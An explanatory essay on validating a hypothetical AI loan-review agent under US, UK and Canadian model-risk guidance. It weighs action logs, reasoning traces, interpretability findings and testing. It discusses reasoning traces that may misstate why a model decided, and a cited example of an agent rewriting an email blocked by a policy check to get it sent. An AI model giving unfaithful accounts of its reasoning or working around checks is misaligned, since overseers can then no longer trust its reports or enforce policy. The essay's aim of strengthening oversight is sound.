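# Can action logs and reasoning traces substitute for mechanistic understanding in validating AI systems?

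## What a conceptual soundness review asks of an AI agent

Model validation is the independent review of a model that an organisation relies on for its decisions. The practice is most developed in banking, where models help set loan terms, estimate losses and work out how much capital a bank needs. Validators, who are independent of the model's developers, examine its design, test it, and state what the bank may use it for and where it stops being reliable.

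For most of the history of model validation, the model was a statistical formula. A credit scorecard, for example, adds up points for a dozen facts about a borrower, and a validator can read every weight and ask why it has the value it has. Banks are now giving similar work to AI agents, in which a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text) chooses and carries out steps, such as calling tools, to complete a task. The network has billions of parameters, and hardly any of them represent something a credit officer would recognise. So the validator usually examines records of what the agent did and the text it wrote while working towards its answer. These records can be extensive, but it is less clear whether they can substitute for understanding how the network computes its answers. That depends first on what the validator has to establish.

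### The parts of a validation

Most of the vocabulary comes from US bank supervisors. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance that stayed in place for fifteen years. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), identifies two main sources of "model risk". The model may contain fundamental errors, or someone may misunderstand the limits of a sound model or use it for a job it wasn't designed for.

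The agencies divided validation into three elements. The *conceptual soundness* review assesses whether a model's design, assumptions, data and construction suit its intended use. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's outputs with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with actual results from a period the developers did not use. *Ongoing monitoring* checks after launch that the model still works as intended as products, customers and markets change.

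Outcomes alone are not enough to validate a loan model. A loan may take years to go bad, and the bank never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The document attached to the letter, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), acknowledges the delay and advises banks to add "early warning" measures that start soon after launch. It also notes that in good economic times, risk estimates tend to become optimistic and the available data may include few periods of stress. Good results are evidence of how a model performs in the conditions that produced them. In a conceptual soundness review, the validator also considers how it would perform in other conditions, before the bank has lost money in them.

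All three elements rest on what the Federal Reserve and OCC called "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need an incentive to find problems, so their bonuses should not depend on the launch. They also need the competence to follow the mathematics and enough influence that management cannot ignore them. The agencies treated a model's developer as an important source of information, but not an objective one, and never the only one. The same caution seems right for agents, because much of the available explanation is text generated by the model under review.

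### An invented loan-review agent

A hypothetical bank that lends to small businesses has built an agent to review loan files. The agent reads the application, tax returns, bank statements and loan officer's notes, and queries a credit bureau, a company that sells credit histories. It checks the file against the bank's written lending policy, then recommends approving the loan, declining it or referring it to a senior underwriter. A loan officer makes the final decision, though a busy officer will mostly follow the recommendation. The language model comes from an outside provider. The bank wrote the instructions, chose the tools and built the surrounding software.

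In a trial on 1,200 past files (also invented), the agent's recommendations matched experienced underwriters' decisions 94% of the time. The developers give the validator this number and would like approval by the end of the month.

The number is respectable, but it measures only agreement with underwriters. Such a comparison is usually called benchmarking. It is not outcomes analysis, because it includes no data on repayment. It also doesn't show whether the 72 disagreements have anything in common. They might be close calls scattered across the portfolio, or they might all involve restaurants.

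### What the agencies expected in 2011

Under SR 11-7, the developer begins with a clear statement of purpose. The developer should document the model's design, theory and logic, which should generally be supported by published research and sound industry practice. The developer also explains the mathematics and approximations in detail, including their weak points, and compares the approach with alternatives. The developer shows that the data suit the model and reasonably represent the bank's own portfolio, and justifies any proxy for data the bank lacks. The validator then critically reviews all of this and runs further tests where necessary.

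A scorecard fits this scheme well because people designed the scheme for scorecards and similar models. The invented agent fits it only partly. The bank can easily state the agent's purpose and can document its own instructions, choice of tools and lending policy. The theory is harder to document. Published research supports the general claim that networks of this type, after training on enough text, can read documents and follow instructions, but it doesn't show how much weight this particular network gives to a borrower's cash reserves, or whether it treats a florist and a roofing contractor alike. The provider assembled the training data for purposes that had little to do with small-business lending, and the validator has no obvious way to show that the data represent the bank's borrowers.

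The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted developers to test a model over a range of input values and "identify situations where the model performs poorly or becomes unreliable". Tests were to include extreme inputs and scenarios beyond ordinary expectations, to find the boundaries within which the model works. For validators, the agencies added sensitivity analysis, in which the validator changes an input slightly and checks that the output moves by a plausible amount. A large jump after a small change can indicate an unstable model, and changing several inputs together can expose unexpected interactions. If the tests showed that the model performed poorly in some situations, management was to consider altering it, relying on it less, limiting its use or starting again.

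This programme is feasible for a scorecard. Ten inputs with five test values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, which a computer can easily score. If the scorecard simply adds up points, the inputs do not interact, so varying each one separately over its five values is enough to determine how the score behaves across the whole grid. That takes only fifty evaluations.

The agent's input is a folder of documents, so there is no list of ten numbers to vary. "A small change" also has no agreed meaning, since deleting the word "not" from a loan officer's note is a tiny edit that can reverse what the note means. The validator should still test the agent, but the tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. With a scorecard, the validator can use the formula to work out the output for untested inputs, but the agent's output on such inputs depends on how its network computes.

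In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked for documentation from which people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it operates, its limitations, and its key assumptions. This required a useful level of detail, but not a full account of every model's inner workings, and for models of the period the formula usually provided it. The agencies wanted an argued case for the design, tests that probed it, and a statement of where the model could fail, not just good test scores.

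### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued it to national banks as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk.

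The agencies kept effective challenge and the division into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, but conceptual soundness now takes up a single paragraph. The validator assesses and documents the model's design (including its assumptions, qualitative judgements and choice of data), its construction and the developers' tests. In a sentence with no counterpart in 2011, the agencies wrote that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that for others different assessments may be more practical, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

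For anyone validating a neural network, this concession is the most important sentence in the document, but it leaves room for interpretation because the agencies did not define "interpretability measures". In credit modelling, the phrase usually refers to techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, such as how many points of a credit score came from late payments. It is unclear whether the phrase could also cover a language model's written account of its own reasoning. A "more practical" assessment may also be less informative than the one it replaces, even if a bank has good reason to use it.

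The mention of benchmarking also deserves some suspicion. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC placed benchmarking under ongoing monitoring and warned that, although a close match counts in a model's favour, a bank should take care not to draw false comfort from it. Two models can agree because both are right, or because they learned from similar data and make the same errors. The second possibility is a real concern when both are language models trained on much the same text. The 94% in the invented trial has a similar problem, because an agent that copies the underwriters will score well even if they were too hard on seasonal businesses.

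The shortened guidance omits the 2011 passages on extreme inputs, sensitivity analysis and the boundaries of a model's performance. Testing now "may include" trials on data from outside the development sample or from a later period, comparison of alternative assumptions, and a critical look at data quality. The Federal Reserve still describes sound validation as work that identifies a model's limitations and errors and clarifies its appropriate use, but most of the instructions for finding those weaknesses are gone.

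The agencies kept more of the old position on models from outside suppliers. They recognised that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology that an in-house developer would share, but wrote that the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, followed by monitoring and outcomes analysis. The bank should also document and justify its own customisations. This splits the review of the invented agent in two. The bank can inspect everything it built, including the instructions, tools, software and policy rules. The network at the centre belongs to the provider, so the validator's understanding of it will be largely limited to what the provider discloses and what the bank's own tests show.

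SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies stated that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide what controls it applies to them.

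So the sentence about interpretability measures does not officially apply to language models, though it suits them well. The hypothetical agent would have been an awkward fit anyway, because it produces the word "decline", and a model produces quantitative estimates under both the 2011 and the 2026 definitions.

Two opinion pieces in American Banker read the footnote differently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes the exclusion as a sign that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework, but says banks must still govern these tools. The second reading fits the footnote better, because the footnote leaves the responsibility with the bank. But the first complaint is also fair, since the footnote gives validators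 no method for meeting that responsibility.

### Why agents strain the old method

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, give a more specific reason than novelty for leaving agents out. They argue that traditional model risk management assumes a model keeps a stable identity between reviews, meaning that its weights, inputs and type of output stay the same until someone records a change. An agent can violate that assumption even if no one at the bank changes the agent.

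Narayanan and Nagaraj trace the trouble to several properties. An agent can take different paths to its answer on identical input, because the language model samples each step of its text with some randomness. The agent picks its tools while it works, so no one can list the tool calls in advance. It may hand work to other agents that nobody has checked recently. And the provider can update the underlying model on its own schedule. In the invented bank, the agent might query the credit bureau first on Monday and last on Tuesday for the same file, and on Wednesday it might be running on a different model. Narayanan and Nagaraj conclude that a validation pass certifies only the reasoning paths that occurred during it.

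That seems right, and it matters for conceptual soundness, because a validator needs some reason to expect the untried paths to resemble the tried ones. Their remedy is more debatable. They would collect at least 500 reasoning traces from each of the highest-risk agents as a baseline, and raise an alarm when later traces drift away from it. They illustrate the scheme with a simulated inventory of 17 agents. This is enough to check the statistics of the alarm, but not whether the text of a trace reflects the process that produces the answer, and the value of the alarm depends heavily on that.

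### What supervisors have offered since

In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request is a formal call for public comment and often comes before new guidance. By early December 2026 there was no clear sign that the agencies had issued it.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC, acting alone, published a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. It announced the framework in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order from that autumn, the agency uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, so even a simple document-reading agent qualifies. The OCC names credit decisioning as one of the uses it has in mind and describes the framework as more applicable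 to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

The central idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure. An examiner looks at what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the agent and how closely people oversee it, and gives less weight to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-following agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The invented loan agent falls somewhere in between because it only makes recommendations, but these decide whether businesses get money, and the officer who signs them off is in a hurry.

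Of the framework's sixteen components, the three most relevant to validation cover model risk management (2.5), testing (2.13), and documentation and auditability (2.14). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), component 2.5 treats certain established principles as potentially instructive for agents, but allows banks to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the system's consequences, rate of change, randomness and reliance on outside models. The range and rigour of testing may likewise depend on what is at stake. The OCC groups testing and auditability under the heading "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls over an agent continue to work.

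Evidence of that is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent's design is sound. A bank could prove that every recommendation passed through an officer and that every step left a record, and still not know why the agent turns down bakeries. The framework indicates what an examiner may ask about, but it creates no new expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster notes. A validator who wants a method for judging an agent's design therefore has to look elsewhere. The obvious source is the 2011 guidance, withdrawn or not, because it is the fullest statement of what the job involves.

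British and Canadian supervisors define a model more broadly than American ones do. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. It makes independent validation one of its five principles, and its definition of a model includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a recommendation in words can count. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions went further in Guideline E-23, which names AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The final version was published in September 2025 and is due to take effect on May 1, 2027. A bank under either regime would find it harder than an American bank to argue that a loan-review agent lies outside model risk management.

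### The records on the validator's desk

Take one file from the invented trial. A bakery asks for $80,000, and the agent recommends decline.

The most straightforward record is the *action log*, in which the surrounding software records the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and effects. Some AI legislation requires companies to keep one. For the bakery, the log lists the documents the agent opened, the query to the credit bureau and the reply, the recommendation, and the message that reached the loan officer's queue. The software writes these entries as events occur, so they do not depend on the model's description of itself.

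The *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes before its answer or action. In the bakery's case, the model writes that cash reserves cover three weeks of costs, while the lending policy requires eight, and concludes that the loan is too risky. The trace reads like an underwriter's memo, which makes it appealing but is also a reason to treat it with care. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a trace reflects what caused the model's answer. The model may have declined the loan because of the reserves, or it may have done so because of the bakery's address and written the sentence about reserves only because such sentences tend to precede the word "decline".

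Researchers distinguish faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how reliably a reader can infer a given property of the model's behaviour from the trace. A trace can be monitorable for a given property without being fully faithful. For example, the agent's traces might omit half of what drives its recommendations but always mention when it has skipped the bureau query. A reviewer could then rely on them to catch skipped queries, though not to explain why the agent declines loans.

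*Mechanistic understanding* is a tested account of how a model's internal computation turns inputs into outputs. For a scorecard, the formula is that account. Nobody has a complete account for a large language model, but a validator might realistically receive an *interpretability finding*, which is a particular claim about the model's internals, such as that a certain feature (a recurring pattern of activity in the network) drives a certain output. If an analyst found a feature that responds to poor neighbourhoods, and showed that suppressing it changed the bakery's "decline" to "approve", the validator would have reason to doubt the memo's explanation about cash reserves.

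A validator can also create new evidence with a *counterfactual perturbation*, which means changing one feature of an input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes. Here the validator would raise the bakery's reserves from three weeks to ten and rerun the file several times, because the agent's answers vary. If the agent still recommends declining the loan, the low reserves were not what prevented approval, even if the trace gave them as the reason.

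All this material concerns one bakery, or at best 1,200 past files, but the bank wants to know how the agent will handle next year's files. The validator therefore needs to know the agent's *failure conditions*, which are describable sets of circumstances in which it will perform badly. For example, the agent might wrongly decline seasonal businesses when their bank statements cover only the slow months. A validator who knew that could have the bank send every such file to a senior underwriter before the agent wrongly declined any of these businesses.

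## Which questions in a review need an account of mechanism

"Is the loan agent sound?" is too broad a question for any one piece of evidence to answer. The validator's first step is to split it into narrower claims, because some of them need no knowledge of the network's internals and others are hard to support without it. For the invented bank, four claims cover most of the ground:

- **What happened.** On the bakery's file, the agent queried the credit bureau and then recommended declining the loan.
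- **Why it happened.** The agent recommended declining because the bakery's cash reserves were too low.
- **What will happen on new files.** The agent will match experienced underwriters as well next year as it did in the trial.
- **What will not happen.** The agent never marks a business down for the neighbourhood it is in.

Good records can settle the claim about what happened. A validator can use the recorded query and reply to check whether the agent queried the bureau, without needing a theory of neural networks.

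A validator who asks why the agent recommended "decline" may want to know which facts in the file made the difference, and can test that from outside by changing the reserves and running the file again. The validator may instead want to know how the network got from the file to "decline", which is a question about mechanism. The bakery's owner, who wants to know what to fix before applying again, needs only the facts that made the difference. The validator often needs to know the mechanism too, because the agent might be comparing the reserves with the eight weeks in the lending policy, or it might lean toward declining whenever the words "three weeks" appear in the loan officer's notes, even in a remark about an oven repair. Changing the reserves in the notes from three weeks to ten could reverse the recommendation in either case, but the two agents would treat other files differently.

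The claim about new files is a prediction, and sampling theory supports it if next year's files come from the same mix of businesses as the 1,200 in the trial, regardless of how the network works. But if the bank opens a branch in a fishing town, or accountants start sending in business plans written by AI, the validator needs some other reason to expect the agent to handle the new files well.

Claims that a system does not do something are the hardest to establish. A single bad file refutes such a claim, and a record without one only limits how often the behaviour is likely to occur. Some are still easy to check, such as the claim that the agent cannot send money. The validator can confirm it by reading the bank's own software and seeing that the bank never gives the agent a tool for doing so. It is harder to show that the agent ignores an applicant's neighbourhood, because even if the bank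 deletes the address from the file, the phone number, the landlord's name and the loan officer's comment about parking all give some indication of where the applicant lives.

### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine proceeds without knowledge of mechanisms more often than its admirers think. He was answering critics who wanted doctors to avoid diagnostic AI systems that could not explain their findings. Evidence of benefit has been enough for doctors to prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium to stabilize patients' moods although its mechanism remains uncertain.

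London also thinks that medical theories are often less reliable than medical trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes the breast and much of the tissue around it, because their theory of cancer implied that taking more tissue would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital that insists on explanations may choose a plausible story over a tested result, and patients get worse care if it picks a less accurate system because doctors can follow it.

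One of London's cases is awkward for both sides. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers took the result as a reason to prefer a model they could read and correct. London replied that the network correctly predicted who dies under current care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care most. He would restrict each system to the exact task on which tests have established its accuracy. He also wants tests on varied data to find where the system fails, trials comparing it with current practice, and audits after launch.

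This is a much higher standard than the hypothetical bank has met. To follow London's approach, the bank would run the agent alongside its underwriters on new applications and track the loans for years. Good results would support predictions about new applications like those in the trial, and the bank would not need to know how the network works.

The support depends on conditions that are easier to meet for drugs. The organisers of a drug trial define who may enrol, every pill contains the same compound, and human bodies change little from year to year. The agent has to take whatever arrives in the folder, and, as Narayanan and Nagaraj pointed out, the provider can replace the underlying model on its own schedule. Applicants also adapt. If word gets round that the agent likes long cash-flow forecasts, next year's files will contain long cash-flow forecasts. (Bacteria adapt to antibiotics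 too, and doctors have to keep checking that the drugs still work.)

London accepts that patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials, and that doctors fill the gap with judgement nobody can inspect. Underwriters do the same, but the agent's blind spots affect every file in the bank rather than only those one underwriter handles. Knowing the mechanism can also help fill the gap. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that breaks down many drugs, so a pharmacist who knows that a new drug depends on this enzyme can warn patients before anyone has tested the combination. A validator would like to warn of problems in the fishing town in the same way.

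London's argument therefore applies to predictions about familiar files, but not to the reason for an individual decision, because a trial measures average effects. It also gives only weak support to claims that something is absent. Trials can miss rare harms, which is why drug regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

### Validating the application

Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, reach a similar conclusion from software engineering. They describe agentic AI as a way of delivering software that carries out several steps inside a company's operations. The whole application has to serve the people it is for, so those people have to validate it. Benthall and Clark doubt that a language model's general performance, however good, could replace that validation. The provider trained the model on general material, without access to the bank's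 private circumstances.

They add that errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a four-step task correctly about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), if errors are independent and it never catches its own mistakes. The invented trial's 94% already includes any compounding, because the trial compares final recommendations. Benthall and Clark would monitor each step as well as the whole, which could show whether the 72 disagreements began with misread tax returns or poor judgement.

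Their design process starts with the people involved and their incentives. The designer turns the users' goals into testable objectives, then assumes that the agent will pursue them effectively and looks for perverse results. One of their checks is whether the agent will distort its own data, which the loan agent could easily do. If it wrongly declines seasonal businesses, they may stop applying, and next year's files will contain fewer of the cases it gets wrong, which would raise its measured agreement with underwriters.

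Benthall and Clark are right that no account of the network could replace this work. Even a complete one would not show the bank whether eight weeks of reserves is a sensible requirement for a bakery. Their method can establish what the agent did and support predictions about the situations that the bank's tests represent. But somebody has to think of a failure before writing a test for it, so the method can support a claim that a failure is absent only if the tests cover that failure. They also argue for a way to design and check agents without reporting an experiment that compares banks or other firms that followed it with those that didn't. Both authors work at Monitaur, which sells software for governing AI, and their conclusion suits that business.

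### Two systems that pass the same tests

The main objection to relying on tests alone is *underdetermination*, which occurs when the evidence fits a rival claim equally well. Two systems can give the same answer on every tested input but compute it differently, so they may give different answers on untested inputs.

Modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, gives a very small example of how this can happen. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions, which allows only 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. They looked inside the trained networks and described two algorithms.

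Both begin by placing each number at a point on a circle. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles and reads off the answer, much as a person would with a clock. In the "pizza" algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. For inputs *a* and *b*, the network gives each candidate answer *c* a score:

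- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest when *c* is the correct sum. The pizza score has an extra factor, which shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle and their midpoint approaches the centre, where all the slices meet. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but the factor falls to about 0.03 for the pairs closest to opposite.

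The trained networks compensate for this weakness by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair of numbers nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, but when Zhong and colleagues cut each one down to its three main circles, the clock network still scored 100% and the pizza network fell to 91.4%. With a single circle, the pizza network scored 32.8% and failed completely when the inputs were certain distances apart. The original answers would not have revealed this weakness, but anyone who knew the algorithm could have predicted which pairs were vulnerable.

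Other researchers dispute that there are two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract procedure despite low-level differences. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had released. The supposed clock network had the same disc-shaped internal pattern as the pizza network, and its activity also depended on the distance between the inputs. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The difference measured after the cuts still stands, but it may be a difference between two versions of one method.

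The dispute should make validators cautious about any confident account of a far larger network, since researchers took two years to challenge the description of a network whose possible inputs all fit on a few sheets of paper. The example illustrates how correct answers can leave a network's method undetermined. But the researchers could test every pair, so there were no untested inputs on which the intact networks could disagree. Evidence that systems with equal scores behave differently on untested inputs has to come from larger tasks.

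D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provided much of the early evidence in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained five copies of BERT, an older language model, and adapted each copy twenty times to particular tasks. The copies differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set things like a network's starting values. On one task, working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then used specially written sentences to measure how strongly each version's choices correlated with the share of women in different occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to a version's accuracy.

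The problem persists in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) covers six training runs of a speech model, again differing only in the seed. Their error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those used in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. The run that scored best on the familiar recordings scored worst on the others.

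Two versions of the loan agent could likewise both match underwriters 94% of the time while only one treats the fishing town fairly. So the trial score cannot support the claim about unfamiliar files, still less a claim of absence. But D'Amour and colleagues found the differences between their models by testing them on inputs chosen to expose a suspected weakness, and did not need to explain the internal computation. Underdetermination is therefore a reason to test more widely, and understanding the mechanism is useful mainly when nobody knows which further tests to run.

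### Choosing a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the difficulty by not using an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the usual practice of building a second, simpler model to explain a complicated one. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases these are.

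Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, without using race itself, so the outputs underdetermine the explanation. A validator has the same grounds for asking whether a reasoning trace describes the computation or merely fits the answer, although a trace isn't a second model.

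Rudin prefers models that people can understand directly, such as a short list of rules. She argues that these need not be less accurate when the data come in well-defined, meaningful columns. A three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), a later paper Rudin co-wrote, argues that underdetermination can be useful. If many models fit the data equally well, some of them may be simple, and the bank can choose one of those.

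*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports the view that opaque models are probably no more accurate than transparent ones on the tabular data lenders usually use. It cites other scholars for this claim and does not test it.

Rudin's approach answers more questions than the arguments from testing, because a scorecard's formula shows both how past scores were calculated and how new inputs will be scored. The validator can also check that the formula has no term for neighbourhood, though a harmless-looking input might still be a proxy for it. But the validator can't tell from the formula whether its predictions will be correct in the next recession.

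Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for structured data, but the loan agent works from folders of documents such as tax returns and handwritten notes, and nobody has a short list of rules that can process those. The bank could still have the language model extract figures from the documents and use a readable scorecard to turn them into a recommendation. A loan officer could then check each figure against the page it came from.

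Benthall and Clark arrive at much the same design, although they start from the view that validation should concentrate on the application. They expect a firm with good tests to find that smaller, more interpretable models can often do the central work. The hypothetical bank would lose some information with this design. For example, the table has no obvious column for a note that the owner's daughter is about to take over the bakery. Before deciding that it needs the opaque design, the bank should run both designs on the same files and track the loans to see how much the lost information matters.

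### What supervisors might accept instead

Some banks will still want the more capable system. The Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, has considered when supervisors might allow it. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) uses "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. In these terms, mechanistic understanding falls under interpretability, and most of the tools banks use fall under explainability.

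Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation from those tools may misrepresent the model's actual decision, change drastically after a small change in the data, or fail to hold for a wider group of customers. There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible. They also say that the reasoning a language model writes out need not reflect how it reached its conclusion. At best, then, such tools give partial support to a claim about why something happened.

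They also note that supervisors ask for the closest review of complex models in important uses, even though these are often the models least able to satisfy it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes furthest, treating an outside supplier's model as unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any agent built on a purchased language model.

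As a compromise, they propose allowing a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall must be limited, and the bank must add safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring, human oversight and "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions.

The invented bank could not yet use this exception. Its trial measured only agreement with underwriters, and the bank has not compared the agent with a scorecard. With better evidence of performance, the safeguards would support a prediction about new files as long as conditions stayed within the tested range. They would offer assurance that the bank will notice trouble and stop the agent in time, but not that a harmful behaviour is absent. Even that assurance depends on the trouble being visible. A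 run of bad approvals will eventually show up as unpaid loans, but if the agent wrongly rejects sound businesses in the fishing town, there will be no defaults to alert the bank.

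## What action logs can and cannot show

A language model on its own only produces text. When the loan agent's model writes a request for a credit history, the surrounding program, called a *harness*, sends the request to the credit bureau and passes the reply back to the model. Every step goes through the harness, so it can record them all. The resulting action log is only as reliable as the harness, which the developers under review built.

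*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for protected agent logs, defines an action as any separate step, such as a tool call, an approval, a request to another agent or a change to a database. It assesses harm across the whole sequence of actions, since earlier steps can make a harmless-looking step matter. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites the email and sends it with a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent complied with the policy or got round it. An auditor also can't tell what an agent looked up or found if the log records a database query without its content or result.

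The loan agent's log therefore needs the versions of the model and of the bank's instructions, the full text the model received (including retrieved documents), the arguments and result of each tool call, the agent's permissions, any human approvals, and the time of each event. Here is how an invented log of the bakery's file might look in live use:

| Time | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
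| 10:02:07 | Run starts with agent software 3.2, instructions version 14 and the provider's September model | The bank requested this configuration. The provider may have served a different model. |
| 10:02:08 | The bank's access system grants permission to read the file, the lending policy and credit histories | The agent could look these things up. This permission did not let it change them. |
| 10:02:09 | The harness sends the model the application, tax returns, bank statements and loan officer's notes (full text stored) | The model received these documents. It may have ignored some of them. |
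| 10:02:31 | Credit bureau query with the bakery's tax number | The agent asked about the right business. |
| 10:02:33 | Bureau reply: one late payment in three years, with a reference number | The harness recorded this reply. The bureau can confirm it. |
| 10:02:40 | The harness retrieves the policy on cash reserves: eight weeks' minimum | The model received this version of the rule. |
| 10:03:12 | Model's text: reserves cover three weeks, policy requires eight | The model wrote this before recommending. Whether it reflects the cause is a separate question. |
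| 10:03:15 | Recommendation: decline | The agent gave this answer. |
| 10:03:16 | Recommendation reaches the loan officer's queue | The answer left the agent and could affect the decision. |
| 10:41:58 | The loan officer's account confirms the decline, eight seconds after opening the file | Someone using that account confirmed it. They may not have read the file. |

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Without the tax number, the validator couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up this bakery or another with a similar name, however many other entries the log contained. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, which is different from finding that the agent broke it.

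Approvals need particular care because a click recorded in an agent's interface may not be a valid approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a click on a confirmation, but the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, had no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the policy. The hypothetical bank's loan system, rather than the agent's own interface, should likewise record each approval, together with the exact recommendation that the officer approved.

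### Who wrote the log

Nian and colleagues found that few agent systems protect their logs against alteration. One way to protect them is a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and almost any change to the data changes it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which each row of the log contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which is calculated from the other two and the row's contents. Editing an old row therefore breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the database could still rebuild the whole chain, so the operator should regularly deposit the latest hash somewhere the operator cannot alter it. The design also lets a bank erase a customer's data without breaking the chain, because the row hashes cover fingerprints of the data and not the encrypted data itself.

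A hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and, in another 14, add a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check. The paper also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

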